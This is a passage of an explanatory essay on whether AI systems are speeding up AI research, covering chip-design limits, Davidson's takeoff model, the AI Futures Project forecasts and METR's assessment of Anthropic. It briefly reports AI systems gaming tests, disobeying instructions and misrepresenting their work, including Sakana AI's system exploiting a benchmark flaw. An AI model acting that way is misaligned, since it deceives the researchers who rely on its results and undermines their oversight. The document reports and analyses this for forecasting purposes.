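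In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, which included the chip-design specialist Andrew Kahng, tried to reproduce the original result and found that older methods and commercial software often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the team had not first trained the program on earlier chips and had used far less computation. The dispute is about whether AlphaChip beats other software. Even if it does, its advantage over the best alternative may be smaller than its advantage over Google's engineers.

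In October 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had substantially reduced the area of parts of the chip it was designing with Broadcom. He added that human designers could have found the same changes, but might have needed another month. That would mean the models sped up the design stage without making the chip much better than people could have made it.

Making code run faster on existing chips doesn't require a new factory. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and test algorithms, cut the training time of one of Google's language models by 1%. Google attributed this to making one important piece of code 23% faster. Those two figures imply that the code took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

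Cunningham and colleagues describe how a process that AI doesn't improve can limit overall progress. If two necessary processes each use half of the computation, and AI removes almost all the computation needed for one of them, the total only falls by about half. Progress speeds up briefly and then stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's peak speed can at most become twice as fast.

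Reported speed-ups need checking as well. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said made common GPU operations 10 to 100 times as fast. The company soon admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the test to skip some of the work.

### How soon chip prices could respond

Better chip designs that existing factories can make would affect prices first. AI might cut the time to design and check a chip from years to months, but manufacturing an advanced chip takes several more months, and the maker then has to test it and produce enough to affect prices. For the first year or so after AI took over the research, buyers would mostly choose among chips that people had already designed.

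New factories take longer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Developing new ways of making chips takes longer still. Ord puts the generation time for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits today, at decades, the far end of his range. AI could shorten all of these delays, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive.

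Such delays matter a great deal in Yudkowsky's model, where the first doubling takes 18 months, each later one takes less time than the one before, and all of them together take three years. The table shows the effect of setting a minimum time for each doubling.

| Shortest possible doubling | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 3 years | 3 years |
| 6 months | 6 years | 11 years |
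| 1 year | 10.5 years | 20.5 years |
| 18 months, as with human researchers | 15 years | 30 years |

If each new generation of chips takes at least one year, AI researchers who think millions of times as fast as people would save only about a third of the time. They could save more if each generation brought more than one doubling, but every generation would still have to go through a factory.

Physics leaves room for many more doublings of energy efficiency. An H100 uses about 700 watts to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Landauer's limit for erasing 16 bits is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, some 15 million times less, which is almost 24 doublings. Silicon transistors can't get close to that, because a switch that used so little energy would make constant errors. Ord warns that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. If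 AI researchers reached the limits of silicon quickly, they would need new materials and new factories, and progress would then depend on the slowest of the three loops.

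## Forecasts that include the feedback, and the evidence so far

To estimate how far the feedback moves a forecast date, a forecaster has to model it together with diminishing returns, bottlenecks and rising budgets. Tom Davidson did this in 2023 by extending Cotra's forecast. In his model, AI systems do a growing share of the research as effective compute increases.

### Davidson's model

The model repeats four steps:

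1. The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. With Davidson's preferred settings, AI can do 20% of mental work, weighted by economic value, at 10³² operations and all of it at 10³⁶.
2. AI takes over that share of software and chip research, and people move to the tasks that remain, so total research effort rises.
3. The extra effort improves algorithms and chips, with diminishing returns.
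4. Better algorithms, better chips and larger budgets raise effective compute, and AI can do more tasks.

The model also includes a feedback through budgets. Once AI can do about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending grows much faster. Davidson guessed that this would happen around 2034. When Scott Alexander reviewed the model on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, he already thought that was far too late.

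The second step depends on how badly the unautomated tasks hold up the rest. Davidson's setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.67, close to the estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Suppose that all research tasks matter equally and that AI can do unlimited amounts of the share it has taken over, f. People then crowd into the remaining tasks, and research effort can rise to at most

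1/(1 − f)³

times its original level. Automating 20% of the tasks roughly doubles the effort, automating half raises it eightfold, and automating 90% raises it a thousandfold. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when people have few tasks left.

Davidson also gave an example of what could happen once AI can do everything. He supposed that 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. By the time AI can replace them, a doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But a company that had trained its AI with 10³² operations over four months could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the same chips. Those copies would finish the work in about two weeks, though Davidson allowed a month. The example assumes that they can divide the work evenly and never have to wait for chips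 to run experiments. Sceptics mainly doubt this assumption.

In the full model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years. Davidson expected AI far beyond human ability to follow within another year. The model forecasts when AI could do these tasks, and companies might take longer to put it to use.

In Davidson's model, the median date for AI that can do everything is 2043. When every input is set to his best guess instead of drawn from a range, the date is about 2040. Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* that adding self-improvement moved the median from 2053 to 2043, cutting a thirty-year wait by a third. This ten-year shift probably overstates the effect of AI doing research, because Davidson's model also lets investors respond to progress. Ordinary growth rates matter about as much, since Crox's corrected figures moved the best-guess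 date by more than five years with the feedback unchanged.

In the interactive version of the model, Alexander found that most changes moved the date of the explosion but did not prevent it. He could prevent it by making bottlenecks very severe, or by assuming that extra researchers working at the same time achieve very little. The "conservative" preset also prevented it, even after he restored those two settings, and he couldn't find out why. The model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty minor ones, which makes it hard to tell which assumptions produce the result.

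#### The spread of task difficulty

The main criticism of the model concerns its assumptions about easy and hard tasks. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to automate 5% of mental work, or 50%. Davidson's code calculates every such requirement from the requirement for 100% of tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%. This has a strange consequence if someone assumes the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computation than Davidson did, but keeps his estimate for 20%.

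| Share of tasks AI can do | Operations required, Davidson's settings | Operations required if the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |

The requirement for automating the easiest tasks falls by a factor of about twelve, only because the requirement for the hardest ones rose. Investors in the model then recognize AI's potential about two and a half years earlier. There is no reason to expect this in the real world. Setting the requirements for easy tasks as fixed fractions of the 20% level would easily fix the problem, but it shows that some of the model's dates depend on a formula Davidson chose for convenience.

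A more serious problem is that, in this model, computation is the only obstacle to automating a task. Davidson argued that the move from 20% to 100% automation could take more than ten years only if full automation were far harder than partial automation. That is true in the model, but in reality the later tasks might also need training data that nobody has collected. A three-year transition could then take fifteen years, even if the computation required stayed the same.

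### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from what AI can already do instead of from the brain. The group had published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, in April 2025. The model relies on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

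The model first extends the time-horizon trend, allowing for changes in computing, staff and AI help, until AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. It then estimates how long AI needs to match the best human researchers at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. After that, AI does all the research. Some inputs come from data and the rest are the forecasters' guesses.

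Taste matters so much in the model because automated coders soon run out of chips for their experiments. Faster coding then helps less and less, while better taste gets more out of each experiment.

The results are less explosive than the group's reputation suggests. Under the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to software research faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Progress can still be fast without a software-driven explosion, because companies keep adding chips. Overall, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of full coding automation, and a 43% chance within three years.

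A mistake about the feedback can move a near-term forecast by years. The group's earlier model, with median settings, had put full coding automation in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. In the earlier model, the group had unintentionally assumed that software does not get harder to improve, and the model also contained a bug.

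METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the new model depends far too much on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that one input could move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The date in the title comes from METR's own model, which doesn't use the time horizon.

#### Forecasting from programmers' speed

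The AI Futures Project partly accepted this criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, guessed that the excess doubles every five months, and thought AI could replace all the programmers once it reached 20:

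log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The method is easier to understand than the time horizon, but nobody has measured the starting value well. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey two months later, Anthropic's employees estimated the uplift at about 4 on average. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029. If the excess also takes ten months to double, the date becomes early 2032.

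After weighing several methods, the three forecasters gave median dates for full coding automation of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had already moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, measures of AI ability should bend upward. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested four such measures. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to the early part of each record. It used each curve to predict later results, mainly those of the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. The best curve was the one with the smallest prediction errors. This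 is a better test than choosing the curve that best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many tests combined into one score | Acceleration |
| METR time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Length of software tasks | Acceleration |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics tests | Acceleration |
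| WeirdML index | Machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No acceleration |

On the three measures that accelerated, two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the trend steepened in 2024, when they first appeared. However, several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, and the data were not enough to determine whether progress had sped up once or was still speeding up. Feedback from AI research would produce continuing acceleration.

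Feedback is unlikely to have caused the 2024 bend. Chan and colleagues collected figures showing that, as late as January 2025, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved. AI systems that did so little of the work can't have doubled the pace of research the year before.

New training methods are a much better explanation. Around 2024 developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The three accelerating measures mostly cover those fields. Models have little chance to use the skills this training develops on WeirdML, and its trend stayed straight, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected the effect to fade. A company can increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it is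 a small part of training, but not once it takes up most of the computation.

More spending can also push growth above the trend. If a company increased its training compute tenfold in one year instead of the usual 3.6-fold, effective compute would grow about 30-fold instead of nearly 11-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.4 times the usual pace, without any speedup from AI-driven research.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

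By the middle of 2026, AI was doing far more of the work. It wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to figures in Chan and colleagues' review. OpenAI reported that nearly every part of the company used AI assistance, and Google said much the same of its coding and technical design.

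Such figures show how much AI does, but not how much faster the company moves. Programmers may produce more code because code has become cheap, and some of it may be worth little. METR (2026) estimated the difference in July with a simple model. If Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code, spend half their time coding, and get no help with anything else, then:

speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

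This formula assumes that code can replace other work fairly easily (a σ of 1). If σ were 0.5, the same eightfold increase would make researchers only 1.8 times as fast. AI may also help with the other half of the job, which would increase the speedup.

Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an unaided engineer would have needed to produce each contributor's daily output in the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of days that fell in one high-output group rose from 7.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calls this suggestive rather than causal, since nobody observed the same engineers working without AI.

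Chan and colleagues also note that time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. At the faster rate, AI could complete projects that take a person several months by mid-2028. This trend is evidence of what AI could soon contribute to research, but it can't show that AI caused the growth, since new training methods would lengthen time horizons in the same way.

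#### Choosing experiments

Research taste is harder to measure, and the AI Futures model depends on it. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results from a test of research taste that P-Zero Research was preparing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans", and Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The tasks had verifiable answers, which suits AI, so the result may not extend to research in general.

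Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. According to the blog Noahpinion, the models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, after five to seven days each. The gap is large, but two people are too few to represent human researchers in general.

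The review by Chan and colleagues also lists weaknesses. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and they can't complete some tasks, so people have to step in. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

A company could therefore get a large speed-up from AI that chooses experiments well but still need people to find the hardest bugs and check the results. In Davidson's terms, those remaining tasks would limit overall progress. Misrepresented work is a particular problem for recursive improvement because false results could mislead research on the next generation of AI.

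### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

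Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

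The earlier period already includes most of the reasoning-model era, so this is a second bend, after the one in 2024. It also came when Kokotajlo had expected progress to slow down. But other things changed at about the same time. At OpenAI, pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, possibly in part because of larger training runs.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

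#### What forecasters made of it

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in their model. All the forecasters now expect an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%.

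They reached the new dates partly by discarding every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

When a model gives something less than a 4% chance and it then seems to happen, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Discarding the simulations that don't match METR's estimate assumes that the estimate is right and that the model's structure is sound enough to keep, so the forecast depends on the most extreme few per cent of the model's settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model and reached no firm conclusion. Requiring simulations to also match a modest 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the forecasts slower, because the simulations that matched both figures had slower growth. The February date is therefore the least convincing of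 the set, though the simpler methods reach 2027 without it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the report with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic considers AI-driven progress dramatically accelerated when its models improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the report, wrote that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

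An example shows how much depends on that "if". Suppose some level of AI is ten years away at the old pace.

| Speed-up today | What happens to it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 years |
| 1.4-fold | Stays constant | 7.1 years |
| 1.7-fold | Stays constant | 5.9 years |
| 1.7-fold | The part above 1 doubles every year | 3.0 years |
| 1.4-fold | The part above 1 doubles every six months | 2.4 years |
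| 1.7-fold | The part above 1 doubles every six months | 2.0 years |

If the speed-up keeps growing, it hardly matters whether it is 1.4 or 1.7 now. METR's figures describe the current speed-up and give little evidence about its growth.

Anthropic's threshold is also lower than the one for an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from AI were not yet large enough to start one, although newer systems were probably getting close. They rely on an analysis by Cunningham and colleagues, in which an explosion requires AI to be able to keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. METR's November report doesn't overturn that judgement, because AI could double the pace of progress and progress could still level off as soon as the company stopped adding chips.

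### Telling feedback from other causes

Better training methods, bigger budgets and AI systems doing research can all produce the same curve for a year or two. They should differ in how the curve continues after that and in where the speed-up appears.

| Observation | If AI research is the main cause | If training methods or spending are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to reach a fixed score | Falls at an increasing rate | Falls at the old rate, or drops once when a new method arrives |
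| Growth in training compute slows | Progress stays fast | Progress slows soon afterwards |
| Reinforcement learning takes up most of training | The faster pace continues | The pace falls back |
| Tasks that are hard to check automatically | Speed up too, perhaps later | Show little change |
| Companies with similar budgets but different internal AI | The one with better AI improves faster | They improve at similar rates |
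| Some research teams work without AI for a few months | Their output drops sharply | Their output changes little |

None of these observations would be decisive alone. For example, AI systems that do research may be best at work that a computer can check, so a speed-up limited to mathematics and programming would fit either explanation. They may also invent the new training method. The last row is the most direct test, because a company could choose at random which teams go without AI, but a company that believes AI doubles its pace has a strong reason not to take it away from any team.

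Most of the other data exist only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers to report how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AIs as researchers. The spending figures would also help show how far progress depends on more chips. In the best investigation so far, METR saw much of this information but could not publish it.
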